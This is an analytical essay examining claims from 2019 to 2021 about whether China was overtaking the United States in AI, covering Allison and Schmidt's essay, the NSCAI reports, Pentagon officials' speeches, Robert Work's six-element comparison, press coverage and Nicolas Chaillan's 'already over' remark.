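Allison and Schmidt also wrote that four in five Chinese students who went abroad now returned home. That figure is misleading for AI. Allison and colleagues reported in a 2021 footnote that more than 90 percent of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years.

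The essay contains a better argument against counting graduates. Allison and Schmidt believed that "brain power matters more than computing power" in AI, and that the brightest 0.0001 percent of people make the difference, or about 7,700 people worldwide and 1,400 in China. In their view, the United States could recruit from the whole world and China essentially only from its own population, so the American pool was more than five times as large. If they were right about who matters, talent was an American advantage.

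### The argument from data

The sixth heading, national operating environments, covers laws, public attitudes and government support. Allison and Schmidt wrote that Chinese people willing to share personal data outnumbered the unwilling by five to one, while Americans were evenly split, even for uses that would clearly improve public health and safety. The survey they cited asked about sharing data in exchange for "benefits or rewards", which sounds more like a commercial offer than a public health or safety measure. The figure measures an attitude, which matters only if it gives Chinese companies more useful data.

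Allison and Schmidt's central argument closely follows *AI Superpowers*, a 2018 book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. They argued that the coming decade would be one of "implementation", in which countries gain more from using existing AI methods than from finding new ones. The decisive advantage in implementation would be the "quantity of quality data", and China, which they called the "Saudi Arabia" of data, would win because it had more.

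The last step is doubtful. Allison and Schmidt gave no source for their statement that China already created and stored far more data than the United States. Castro and colleagues ranked China first for data overall, because it had more internet subscribers and mobile payments, fewer regulatory barriers, and more than twice as much data from connected devices. But they estimated that the United States had more "productivity data", 966 million terabytes against 684 million, which gives it the larger total when data from connected devices is added. They also ranked the United States first for health records, maps and genetic data.

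MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), published five months before Allison's essay, also challenged the second step. It compared the two countries' data on quantity, depth, quality, diversity and access. China had the advantage in depth, because its apps recorded so much of what people did offline, and in access to data from public cameras. American data was more accurate, better organized and more diverse. Even on quantity, the comparison was mixed, since Facebook had 2.3 billion users around the world and WeChat had 1.1 billion, mostly in China. Data is also less interchangeable than oil, since records of what people eat will help an app recommend restaurants but won't help a navy identify submarines.

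In August 2020, Allison and Schmidt treated the pandemic as a test of the AI race in a shorter article for Project Syndicate, *Is China Winning the AI Race?* They claimed that China was "already surpassing US capabilities where it matters most", according to the reprint in The ASEAN Post. This was much stronger than their essay from the same month, in which they gave the United States a narrow lead for another five years. They cited China's use of health-code apps and tracking software to enforce quarantines, and credited its success to large datasets. But China had also locked down the 60 million people of Hubei province. They offered no way to separate the software's effect from the lockdown's, and the lockdown seems likely to have accounted for most of that success.

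### The exception for breakthroughs

Allison and Schmidt never argued for the first step, that the next decade would be one of implementation. They introduced it with "to the extent that", and then wrote that if the biggest advances came instead from "breakthrough leaps, like the development of deep learning", the advantage would lie with the United States. For this they cited Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's article "China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance". The essay therefore makes two opposite conditional forecasts, and Allison and Schmidt's "best judgment" that China would pass the United States follows from only one of them. They did not explain why they thought that one more likely.

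On the harder version of the Stanford reading test, the best score still listed from before BERT, a new method from Google, is 74.3, from September 2018. By mid-November, a joint team from iFlytek and the Harbin Institute of Technology had reached 82.4 with a program built on BERT. The new method had raised the best score by eight points in about two months, and extra consumer data had never produced a similar gain. But the American advantage had a limit, since a Chinese team used the method to set the new record.

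MacroPolo had also suggested that new methods might reduce the need for user data, which would make advanced chips and research talent more important. Allison and Schmidt expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced semiconductors, enterprise software and quantum computing for the next decade. Allison and colleagues made the connection in 2021, when they reworded the exception to cover breakthroughs in "algorithms and hardware".

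These concessions are the best reply to the charge that the essay was simply alarmist. Allison and Schmidt wrote openly that they wanted to "sound an alarm", admitted that a full assessment would need much more detail, and named several areas where they expected America to stay ahead. "Peer" can reasonably describe two countries with different strengths, but "full-spectrum" is harder to defend, since they put China behind in breakthrough research, elite talent and the chips on which AI runs. The Center for Data Innovation comparison by Castro and colleagues put the United States ahead overall. China earned 19.3 of its 32.3 points there for data and adoption, the two areas that Allison and Schmidt stressed most. In the other areas combined, the United States led by about 35 to 13.

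## The AI commission's reports of 2019 and 2021

Schmidt chaired the AI commission throughout this period, but the commission was more cautious than he and Allison were. Its interim report of November 2019, a draft of its final report in January 2021, and the final report that March all treated the United States as the overall leader. Over those 16 months, the commission gave China more credit for what it had already achieved and changed the wording of its forecast more than once.

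### Trends and advantages in the interim report

In 2019, NSCAI set out five "trendlines of concern": research and development, commercial competition, military-civil fusion, military modernization and talent. Its strongest figures were on research, including Cady and Etzioni's projection that Chinese authors would soon overtake Americans in highly cited papers. The commissioners also pointed out that the US budget request for core AI research outside defense had grown by less than 2 percent in a year.

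Their evidence for the other trends was thinner. They wrote that China's big technology companies "may soon eclipse" their American counterparts in global reach and sophistication, but gave no measure of either. They noted that Chinese researchers were developing AI for drone swarms and decision support, which is evidence of what the Chinese military wanted but not of what it had in service. On talent, they saw only early "troublesome signs" that America was becoming less able to attract and keep the best people.

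A few pages later comes a list of American advantages, which people have quoted much less:

- Around 80 percent of the foreign students who earned computer science doctorates in the United States, including those from China, stayed in the country afterwards.
- The United States had more than 2,000 AI startups, twice as many as its nearest competitor.
- It had three-quarters of the world's top 100 AI startups and about half of the private AI companies worth more than a billion dollars.

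The commissioners also considered American universities the top centers for AI research. They thought the American advantage was even larger when each side's allies and their assets were counted.

The startup figures depend heavily on what counts as an AI company and who draws up the list, which may be why the American share is three-quarters on one list and half on another. The figure for doctorates is more important, because the commission regarded talent as the most valuable part of AI. It also bears directly on one of the five worries. China was trying hard to bring its researchers home, but most of those who had trained in America were staying there. However, the figure covers only people who had already come. If fewer good students were choosing American universities, the share who stayed could remain at 80 percent while the total fell. The commissioners had this problem in mind by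 January 2021, when they wrote that the world's best scientists "may be staying home or migrating elsewhere".

The two lists are compatible, because most of the first consists of growth rates, plans and projections, while most of the second describes positions the United States held in 2019.

The commissioners also questioned Allison and Schmidt's argument about data, writing that the technical advantage of having more of it "may be overstated". They expected extra data to be worth less as algorithms improved, and thought engineers could supplement it with artificial data. They considered China's data unsurpassed for understanding Chinese shoppers but thought it might not help much with anything else. Schmidt signed the report's opening message a month before Allison published the essay in which he argued that data would decide the contest, and nine months before adding his own name to that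 essay.

The interim forecast was fairly mild. NSCAI wrote that the United States "could lose its status" as the main home of AI research, development and use in the coming decade if current trends were not reversed. The sentence does not name a successor, although the commissioners obviously had China in mind.

### How the forecast changed in 2021

The commission circulated a draft of its final report for public comment, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) stated, without attaching a condition, that China "could surpass the United States as the world's AI superpower" within the next decade. Schmidt used nearly the same words in his Senate statement a month later.

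Elsewhere in the draft, the commissioners credited China with the "might, talent, and ambition" to *challenge* American technological leadership. In the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, they merged the two sentences, writing that China had the might, talent and ambition to *surpass* the United States as world leader in AI "in the next decade if current trends do not change". The new verb is stronger, but the commissioners also restored the condition from 2019. Read strictly, the sentence is about what China was capable of. The commissioners did not write that China would, or even probably would, overtake the United States.

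The NSCAI commissioners came closest to giving odds in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the ninth chapter of their final report. The chapter kept three sentences from the draft, which said that the leading indexes "generally place the United States ahead of China", that the gap was closing quickly, and that China had "a reasonable chance" of becoming the leading center of AI innovation in the coming decade. The commissioners did not give a number, and "a reasonable chance" could mean one in four or better than even.

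The final report also contains a separate forecast about the armed forces, with a condition of its own.

| Document | What could happen | When | Condition in the same sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, interim report, November 2019 | The United States loses its place as the main home of AI | Coming decade | No reversal of current trends |
| NSCAI, draft, January 2021 | China passes the United States as the "AI superpower" | Within the next decade | None |
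| NSCAI, final report, summary | China is able to pass the United States as world leader in AI | Next decade | Current trends do not change |
| NSCAI, final report, chapter 9 | China has a "reasonable chance" of becoming the leading center of AI innovation | Coming decade | None |
| NSCAI, final report, summary | The US armed forces lose their technical advantage | Within the next decade | They do not adopt AI faster |

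The description of China's position at the time changed more than the forecast did. In 2019, the commissioners wrote that Chinese companies were "poised to become leaders" in applied AI. The January draft described China as already a peer in "some areas" of research and applications, and more advanced than the United States in some applications. In March, Schmidt and Work called it a peer in "many areas" in their letter at the front of the final report. China's position is unlikely to have changed that much in two months, so the new wording probably reflects a choice of emphasis. The difference in authorship also matters, since the letter was from two people and the draft was from the whole commission.

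The commissioners did not list the "current trends" beside the forecast that depends on them, and at least one of the trends from 2019 had already begun to change. *Accelerating AI Innovation*, chapter 11 of NSCAI's final report, put government spending on AI research outside defense at just under $1 billion in fiscal year 2020. The Trump administration had proposed $1.5 billion for 2021, which the commissioners still thought far too little. But growth of about 50 percent in a year is a different trend from growth of 2 percent, and the commissioners did not explain how much change would invalidate the forecast.

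### "Not prepared to defend or compete"

In their letter in the final report, Schmidt and Work also told Congress that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". This was mainly a complaint about the US government, not a verdict on China's lead.

"Defend" referred to attacks that use AI, such as disinformation, hacking and cheap drones fitted with AI software. Schmidt and Work expected such attacks from criminals and terrorists as well as from rival states. "Compete" covered the government's failure to organize, invest and put AI to use. They wrote that apart from some experiments and "a few small AI programs", the government was far from ready. The business executives on the commission found this especially frustrating, because they knew from experience that large institutions could adopt AI. Schmidt and Work wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies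 to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

In the January draft, NSCAI compared the government with American industry and wrote that it lagged behind the commercial state of the art in most kinds of AI, including basic business automation. This finding did not depend on how advanced China was in AI. The commissioners also wrote that the United States remained unprepared "despite our private sector and university leadership in AI".

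The forecast about the armed forces combines the two claims. A Chinese military that adopted AI well could overtake an American one that adopted it badly, even if American companies and universities stayed ahead. But this would have required the Chinese military to be much better than the Pentagon at adopting AI, and the existence of Chinese plans and research does not establish that it was.

### How the press reported the final report

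Several outlets quoted the commission accurately in their articles. Axios and the British technology site ITPro printed the conditional sentence in full. The distortions were mostly in headlines and summaries.

Axios ran the headline "China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more". This keeps a condition but reduces it to money. It also turns China's ability to surpass the United States into a prediction that China will dominate. According to the article itself, the United States still had "just a few years' lead".

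The headline of The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021) adds China to the commission's complaint about readiness. In Schmidt and Work's letter, the quoted phrase ends with "in the AI era", and the letter first names China four paragraphs later. As evidence of the lack of readiness, the article quoted the commission's criticism of Pentagon processes that relied too heavily on PowerPoint and of data that was "stovepiped, messy, or often discarded". These are good reasons to think the Pentagon was unprepared, but they have nothing to do with how advanced China was. The article also said that China "could likely soon" replace the United States as the leader, whereas the commission had given a time frame of a decade and made its prediction conditional.

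ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats* reported the same complaint, and its headline, which doesn't mention China, is closer to what Schmidt and Work meant.

The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* is the clearest case of a forecast becoming a statement about the present. The magazine, which opposed the commission's proposals, attributed to it the argument that China "appears to be sprinting ahead of the United States". As evidence, it quoted the passage in which Schmidt and Work called China a peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. Being a peer does not mean being ahead, so the article overstated the warning and made the commission look more alarmist than it was.

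FedScoop made a subtler mistake when it reported that Schmidt and other commissioners thought the United States was only a few years from being surpassed. A week before the final report, Schmidt had told the Senate that the American lead was one or two years, which is different from how soon China would overtake the United States. FedScoop may have had another remark in mind, but Axios's "few years' lead" suggests that the commissioners meant the size of the gap.

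Other outlets were closer to the original. The Washington Times (2021) wrote that the country had to spend billions or "risk getting left behind in China's dust", which is colorful but still conditional. VentureBeat, a technology news site, kept the "could" in the forecast about military superiority but left out the condition. Jodi Xu Klein's article in the South China Morning Post began with the commission's advice to compete head-on with China without cutting all ties in research and business.

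The commission was partly to blame. Its report was very long, and many journalists naturally turned to the letter at the front. In it, Schmidt and Work wrote that they took seriously China's ambition to become the world's AI leader within a decade. The Nation and The Washington Times both quoted that passage. Schmidt and Work did not add "if current trends do not change" or mention anywhere in the letter that the United States was ahead. The report did not present the findings of the leading indexes until chapter 9.

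### What the commission expected of AI

The commission's forecast also depended on how AI would develop. In 2019, NSCAI planned for narrow systems and wrote that machines were "far inferior" to people at learning broadly, using common sense and applying lessons from one task to another. The commissioners expected the most useful systems to work alongside people, taking over tasks that were dangerous or impossible for a person alone.

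This was a sensible assumption for a body that had to advise the Pentagon on what to buy. It also suggested that progress would be gradual. If every use of AI needs its own data, testing and engineering, a country gets ahead by doing a great deal of this work, and one breakthrough is unlikely to decide the competition. That makes adoption extremely important, and the commissioners thought the US government was weakest at adoption.

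By 2021, the commissioners had seen GPT-3 and took it seriously. According to their January draft, language software could already answer questions, write meaningful text and produce computer code from a description. They expected researchers to build systems that could summarize complicated material and hold humanlike conversations. This describes a chatbot quite well, almost two years before ChatGPT. But they discussed such systems as one part of teamwork between humans and machines, and did not suggest that language models might become the center of the field.

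In its final report, NSCAI mainly expected researchers to spend the next decade building existing knowledge into AI systems, finding new ways for them to learn, and making them more robust and trustworthy. It predicted progress in "hybrid" methods, which combine different approaches to AI, such as neural networks and symbolic rules. It also expected new methods to learn more efficiently, which the draft had said would reduce the need for vast amounts of data. By contrast, OpenAI had built GPT-3 mostly by making an earlier model much larger and training it on much more text.

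NSCAI wrote in the draft that breakthroughs in more general AI were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", though it thought the United States should keep working toward them. In 2019, it had noted only that people disagreed about the timing.

At the same time, the commissioners came to think AI was even more important. In 2019, they called it a general-purpose technology and compared themselves to Americans of the late 19th century trying to guess how electricity would change war and society. In March 2021, they wrote that AI was "not even comparable" to a general-purpose technology like electricity, though they used Thomas Edison's description of electricity to explain what AI would do. They saw "no AI slowdown in sight".

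NSCAI complained in chapter 11 that American companies were concentrating too heavily on machine learning, and it wanted federal money to support a wider range of approaches. Those alternatives would have been very useful if machine learning had stalled. But it now looks odd that the commission counted this concentration of money and effort as an American weakness, since it had produced GPT-3.

### Computing power and Taiwanese chips

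The commission was more perceptive about computing power. Schmidt and Work worried that "only a few big companies and powerful states" would be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs, because frontier work needed rapidly growing amounts of processing power and data. Meanwhile, tools for ordinary uses of AI were spreading and getting cheaper, so the commissioners expected AI to become both more common and more concentrated.

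The commissioners treated the concentration mainly as a problem within the United States. Universities and startups could not afford to train the most advanced models. In chapter 11, NSCAI cited research finding that 131 AI professors had left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018, while another 90 had taken industry jobs but stayed at their universities part-time. It also cited a report that large technology companies had bought 90 percent of Silicon Valley's AI startups between 2013 and 2018. The commissioners feared that all this would eventually weaken American research.

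The rising cost of advanced models could also have helped the United States against China. If the best AI required enormous spending, the country with the richest AI companies had an advantage, and the commission had written in 2019 that American companies led the world in AI research. But in chapter 11 the commissioners listed the rising cost only as a threat to American competitiveness. They wanted the government to give more researchers access to computing power, a goal that was compatible with a growing American lead in the most advanced AI.

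Hardware was a clearer American strength, but a precarious one. Robert Work said at the launch of the final report that the United States was two generations ahead of China in advanced hardware such as semiconductors, according to an article excerpted by the consulting firm WestExec. (A generation is one major step in chip-making technology.) But American companies had most of their advanced chips made abroad. In their letter, Schmidt and Work wrote that a single plant, separated from China by only 110 miles of water, produced the vast majority of the world's cutting-edge chips. The plant was in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Work warned that if China absorbed Taiwan, the United States could go from two generations ahead to "maybe two generations behind".

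The commissioners had good reason to be concerned. In the draft, NSCAI cited a Defense Department estimate that the United States would do only 8 percent of all chip fabrication by 2022, down from 40 percent in the 1990s. Schmidt and Work added that they did not want to overstate the danger. In Work's scenario, China would have to seize or absorb Taiwan with its chip plants in working order, so he was warning about a war or a political crisis more than forecasting technology. A blockade or a damaged plant would also have hurt China, to the extent that its companies depended on the same supplier.

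In its final report, NSCAI recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. To keep that lead, it called for more domestic chip factories and for export controls, coordinated with allies, on chipmaking equipment. Schmidt told Axios that hardware was much easier to control than algorithms, which inevitably cross borders. Washington could therefore use chip policy to slow China's progress as well as speed up its own. Much of the equipment that Chinese chipmakers needed was designed or made in the United States, and the US government had already begun to restrict their access to it.

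## Pentagon leaders and Robert Work's six-part comparison

The AI commission could only advise, while the Pentagon would have to buy AI for the armed forces and make it work. Two defense secretaries and two JAIC directors gave their own warnings between 2019 and 2021. In their main public statements, the four talked mostly about what China wanted and how slowly their own department was adopting AI, and none said that China was ahead.

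### Esper on being first

Esper made the boldest claim in *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, his speech to the commission's conference in November 2019. He said that whichever nation harnessed AI first would have a "decisive advantage" on the battlefield for "many, many years". This is a claim about how AI would affect war, so someone could believe it and still think that the United States was ten years ahead.

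Esper's evidence was historical. As a young infantry officer in 1991, he had seen smart bombs, stealth aircraft and GPS overwhelm a Soviet-equipped Iraqi army. America's adversaries had been trying to catch up ever since, he said, and in July 2014 Russian forces surprised the world by devastating several Ukrainian units within minutes. By that account, the American advantage lasted about 23 years, which fits "many, many years". But this is only one case, and Esper did not mention any AI in the Russian attack, which combined drones, cyberattacks and artillery.

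He also compared AI to the space race, in which "whoever gets there first" would dominate, and asked the audience to "set aside Sputnik". But Sputnik is relevant to the comparison, because the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the United States took the lead afterwards. If anything, this suggests that a country can start second and still win.

Ten months later, Esper made a milder claim in *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*, saying that countries that are first to harness such technologies "often" gain a decisive advantage. He called China and Russia "near-peer rivals", whereas Allison and Schmidt had called China a full peer a month earlier. He also said that the United States must "continue to lead". His most striking example of AI in combat was an American simulation run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency,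 in which an AI system soundly beat an experienced F-16 pilot.

Work later quoted Esper as saying the winner would have an advantage for "decades". In these two speeches Esper spoke only of "years", so Work may have strengthened the claim from memory or had another occasion in mind.

### What China wanted and what it could do

Chinese intentions were easy to document because Beijing had published them. Esper, Groen and Austin all cited its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Esper added that the Chinese military hoped to "leapfrog" American technology and was investing in cheap, long-range uncrewed submarines. All this is good evidence of effort, but it doesn't show that China had built submarines that worked.

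Esper made fewer claims about what China could already do. In 2019 he said that China was exporting some of the most advanced military drones to the Middle East, and that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including lethal strikes. Breaking Defense's *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics* reported that he clearly stressed the word "advertised" and interpreted this as a sign of some skepticism. It also explained that a weapon that attacks anything warm and roughly human-sized is much easier to build than one that can tell a soldier from a civilian. So even if the advertisements were accurate, they would be stronger evidence of a willingness to sell crude autonomous weapons than of superior AI.

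Surveillance was a better example. China was already using AI to watch and repress its Uyghur population, which takes real skill in recognizing faces and sorting data. It also takes cameras everywhere and a government that doesn't need to ask permission, advantages that would not carry over to a war at sea. In the same November 2019 appearance, Esper urged people not to dismiss such warnings as "scaremongering". He had a fair point about surveillance, but he offered no comparable evidence of Chinese AI in military use.

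Austin's speech in July 2021 was almost entirely about intentions. Beijing "already talks about" using AI for surveillance, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, Seldin reported him saying. He called China the "pacing challenge", the Pentagon's term for the rival it measures its plans against, and promised to "compete to win", according to Breaking Defense's *SecDef Austin Commits US To ‘Responsible AI’* (2021). He also committed $1.5 billion to the JAIC over five years, according to Defense One's *SecDef Teases New Deterrence Strategy, Vows Billions More for AI* (2021). That is $300 million a year for one office, whereas Work had recommended three months earlier that the whole department spend about $8 billion a year on AI research and development.

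### Shanahan, Groen and the problem of counting

Jack Shanahan's urgency was mostly about the Pentagon itself. In JAIC's *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan Media Briefing on AI-Related Initiatives* (2019), his opening statement to reporters that August, he doubted that he would ever be satisfied with how fast the Pentagon was adopting AI, but he did not claim that China was ahead. A year earlier the JAIC had a handful of people and no money, and it now had just over 60 government employees. He warned against hype and said he had not yet found any AI "silver bullets".

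He sounded more alarmed in December, when he told students and faculty at the Naval War College that the Chinese were "sprinting to incorporate AI technology in all aspects of their military". In an interview after the speech, he called AI a strategic competition but not an arms race, according to the U.S. Naval War College's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Tells Naval War College Audience*. He also said the Pentagon had to speed up "regardless of what China does or does not do", but he gave a hypothetical example about China. If in 15 years China had a fully AI-enabled force and the United States did not, he thought, the risk of failure would be unacceptably high. He did not estimate how likely this was.

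Michael Brown gave the most balanced comparison of any serving official in 2019. He ran the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. At a Senate hearing that March, he said, without giving figures, that China probably had more patents and more money going into startups. He thought the United States still led in education, AI hardware and long-term research.

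Shanahan's testimony at the same hearing showed how little the Pentagon knew about its own AI (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense*, 2021). He said it had 511 projects focused mainly on AI in fiscal year 2018, though the number depended on who was counting, and he couldn't yet say whether they served a common purpose. The services were supposed to coordinate with the JAIC on any AI project costing more than $15 million a year, but that system was not fully in place.

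The government also had no agreed definition of AI to determine what should be counted. Congress had told the defense secretary to produce one by 13 August 2019. Three months after that deadline, and two weeks after Esper's speech about harnessing AI first, the government still had only the working definition in the law itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019). The Pentagon lacked a reliable account of its own AI, which any comparison with China's armed forces would have required.

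When a reporter asked Michael Groen in April 2021 whether he agreed with Schmidt that China was perhaps two years behind, he called measuring advantage in AI "a very difficult undertaking". He would say only that American universities were unsurpassed, small American companies were very inventive, and China had the "organizational efficiency" of an autocracy. He thought the Chinese were "surging forward", but his deepest worry was about the JAIC. He said he sometimes lay awake wondering whether it was moving fast enough and concluded that it was not.

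### Work's reasons for each element

Groen was speaking at the Pentagon briefing of 9 April 2021, where Robert Work gave the most detailed public comparison of the period. Work was presenting the AI commission's judgment, not the Pentagon's. DVIDS's *Defense Leaders Discuss DOD's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2021), the department's own record of the event, lists him as the commission's vice chair.

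Work corrected the reporter who thought he had put China "way ahead", then went through the six elements of the AI stack. The table gives his reasons from Rev's transcript.

| Element | Who was ahead | Work's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | United States | It attracts the best people from around the world, though poor immigration policy could end this |
| Hardware | United States | None, except that the advantage belonged to "the West more broadly" |
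| Algorithms | United States | None; China was pushing hard and could catch up in five to ten years |
| Data | China | It has a lot of data and fewer privacy restrictions |
| Applications | China | It is "very good at that" |
| Integration | China | It has a coherent strategy for putting the other elements together |

Work gave these short reasons at a press briefing, and he was surer of some than others. He said the commission "knew" about the advantage in hardware, "believed" there was one in talent, and "thought" there was one in algorithms.

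Work's reason for integration is the weakest. Integration is an engineering problem, and a national strategy may lead to good engineering but does not show that any has been done. Work seems to have given China credit for being organized, and his main complaint about the United States was that it was not. "We do not have a strategy to win the competition," he said at the start. His fellow commissioner Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle, made the same complaint three weeks later, calling American efforts "disparate, disconnected", as quoted by Malloy (2021) in *Can the US win the AI race with China?*. Both may well have been right about Washington, but American disorganization does not make it easier for China to fit software into its warships.

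Work also argued that China must know it wasn't leading yet, because it had announced a target of leading by 2030. This is a sensible inference, but it only concerns what Chinese leaders thought in 2017, when they set the target.

Near the end, he said Americans should treat the competition the way a politician treats an election: "You have to run like you're losing." This is good advice for a candidate, but it is also a reason to be careful with public warnings from anyone who follows it, since they will sound the same whether they are ahead or behind.

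### Three to three

Work concluded that the United States was "slightly ahead or ahead" in three elements and China in the other three. The Breaking Defense headline *China Leads US In 3 Of 6 AI Areas* was accurate, but "US Leads China in 3 of 6 AI Areas" would have been just as accurate. The count does not show who was ahead overall because it does not account for how much each element matters or how large each lead was.

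To see how much this matters, suppose a panel scores each country out of ten on each element. The scores below are invented, but the leader in each element is the one Work named.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | 8 | 7 |
| Hardware | 8 | 6 |
| Algorithms | 8 | 7 |
| Data | 6 | 8 |
| Applications | 7 | 8 |
| Integration | 6 | 7 |
| **Total if all six count equally** | **43** | **43** |
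| **Total if hardware and algorithms count double** | **59** | **56** |
| **Total if data and applications count double** | **56** | **59** |

The winner depends on how the categories are weighted. With equal weights, the two countries tie. Counting hardware and algorithms twice adds 16 points to the American total and 13 to the Chinese total, so the United States wins by three. Counting data and applications twice gives China a three-point win.

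How much each part of the comparison should count depends on what the AI is for. A police force that wants to recognize faces needs many labelled pictures and a product that officers can use, but only moderately good chips. A company that wants to train a language model much larger than anyone else's needs an enormous number of advanced chips. In April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, reasonable people could disagree about which kind of AI would matter more.

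Work gave some parts of the comparison more weight than others, though he assigned no numbers. He judged that the United States was ahead overall because it led in talent, hardware and algorithms, which were "so central and important to the stack". He didn't explain why they were more central than data, where he had put China ahead. Breaking Defense suggested that America's advantages lay in the more fundamental layers and China's mostly in the more visible ones, but it also described data as the second most fundamental layer, after people. A better argument for giving data less weight was the commission's doubt, in its 2019 report, that having more data was as valuable as people thought.

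Breaking Defense described the American lead in all three elements as narrow. Work had not said this, and he put the hardware lead at two generations, which is not narrow. But he also repeated his warning that China could reverse that lead by seizing Taiwan's chip plants. Swapping the two hardware scores in the example puts China ahead 60 to 55, even if hardware and algorithms count double. If the United States is ahead because of its chips, its overall lead therefore depends on Taiwan.

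Adding up scores is rather crude because it assumes that strength in one element can make up for weakness in another, which is often false. For example, a country cannot train a model without processors, however much data it has.

### What was publicly known about Chinese military AI

Work compared whole countries. In 2019, the best public evidence on the armed forces alone was probably the testimony that Elsa Kania, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in June. She had worked for several years using only open sources, such as Chinese military newspapers, speeches and academic writing.

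In CNAS's *Chinese Military Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Kania reported that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expected war to become "intelligentized", with AI as important as information networks had been. The PLA was experimenting with AI, including in war games, and closely studying American ideas. She thought that it might even offset American military power if it succeeded, but found that it still faced "critical challenges" in talent, managing data and adapting as an organization.

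Data and integration were two of the three elements in which Work put China ahead. He and Kania can both be right, since Chinese shopping apps may produce vast amounts of data while the PLA struggles to organize its own. If so, a national lead in data is little help in judging the military balance, the Pentagon's main concern.

Evidence of what the PLA was buying came later. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies had published in 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. They noted that most earlier studies of military AI had focused more on what countries hoped to do than on what they could do at the time. Esper's and Austin's speeches also focused more on what countries hoped to do.

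The contracts are much better evidence than speeches because they show that Chinese units were spending money on AI. The Record's *China's PLA has made extraordinary progress in procuring AI for combat* emphasized this in its headline. But a contract does not show that the equipment arrived or worked. The 343 contracts were only about half a percent of the records, though this could greatly understate the PLA's interest in AI, since it had strong reasons to keep its most sensitive purchases secret. The study covered only the PLA, so it could not show who was ahead. It also found that the PLA regarded the United States as a role model in developing AI, which would be unusual if China had already surpassed it.

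The study appeared in October 2021, after all the statements by Esper, Shanahan, Groen and Austin. The officials may have had similar or better information from American intelligence, but they did not present it, so the public could not check it. Public evidence supported their statements about China's ambitions and, by the end of 2021, about its purchases. None of them had claimed that the PLA was ahead in AI, and the public evidence did not support that claim.

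Groen said at the briefing that military-civil fusion took inventions from Chinese entrepreneurs "directly into the PLA". CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a later study of Chinese military purchases, partly supports this claim. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers reported no state ownership, and these suppliers together won more AI-related contracts than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But 11 of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defense sector, so the PLA still bought much of its AI from organizations that had long supplied its other equipment.

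## Nicolas Chaillan's statement that the contest was already over

Esper, Shanahan, Groen and Austin did not go as far as saying that China was ahead. Nicolas Chaillan went much further in October 2021, about a week after leaving the Air Force, when he told the *Financial Times* that the contest was "already over". He began to qualify this the next day, but several outlets that repeated the quotation never mentioned the qualification.

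### His job and his resignation letter

Chaillan became the Air Force's first chief software officer in May 2019, but many reports called him the Pentagon's former software chief. The mistake is understandable because, as MeriTalk reported, he had also co-led a Pentagon-wide program on DevSecOps since August 2018. DevSecOps is a way of making software in which programmers, security specialists and the people who run the systems work together from the start. Both jobs would have taught him a great deal about how the American military builds and buys software, but neither was an intelligence post. The grander title may therefore have led readers to expect more expertise on China than his work required.

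Chaillan announced his resignation in a LinkedIn letter on 2 September 2021. According to The War Zone's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race*, he asked the Pentagon to stop putting majors and lieutenant colonels with no relevant experience in charge of cloud and security systems for millions of users. He wrote that nobody would put an untrained pilot in a cockpit. FCW's *Air Force chief software officer to resign* (2021) quoted him as saying that he was "unempowered to fix basic IT issues" and that his office had "no billet [authorized staff position] and no funding". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, weakening support for joint all-domain command and control, a plan to connect the sensors and data networks of all the armed services, finally prompted him to resign. Defense One (2021) noted that he also wanted more time with his family.

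The Stack (2021) noted that Chaillan also described substantial successes in the letter. One involved AI, which he said was slowly moving onto Air Force jets to assist pilots.

Chaillan's September letter discussed China mainly because of its size. Fox News' *Pentagon official resigns in protest over US lagging behind China* (2021) quoted his fear that in 20 years American children would have "no chance competing" with a country that had so many more people. But his warning was still conditional, since he also wrote that the United States could win by being "smarter, more efficient, and forward-leaning", according to The Hill's *Former Pentagon official says China has won artificial intelligence battle*.

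### The interview and the correction

In an interview published on 10 October, Chaillan told the *Financial Times* that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years". In his opinion, the contest was "already a done deal" and "already over". He also said cyber defenses in some government departments were at "kindergarten level".

A day later, The Washington Times (2021) quoted Chaillan as saying that "we have not lost the war but we need to wake up". He then posted a correction on LinkedIn, which Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* (2021) reproduced. He wrote "I never said we lost" and said his point had been that America would have no fighting chance in 15 years "if we don't wake up NOW". By 14 October he had repeated the denial in an argument with an Army official, saying "I never said we lost the AI war."

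Overt Defense took this to mean that the newspaper had misquoted Chaillan. He was right in a narrow sense, because the word "lost" came from the headline, not from his quoted words. But "already over" and "a done deal" mean much the same as "lost", and he attached no condition to either. He did not explain those phrases in the post. He may have meant that the outcome in 15 to 20 years was settled unless the Pentagon changed, which his September letter makes plausible.

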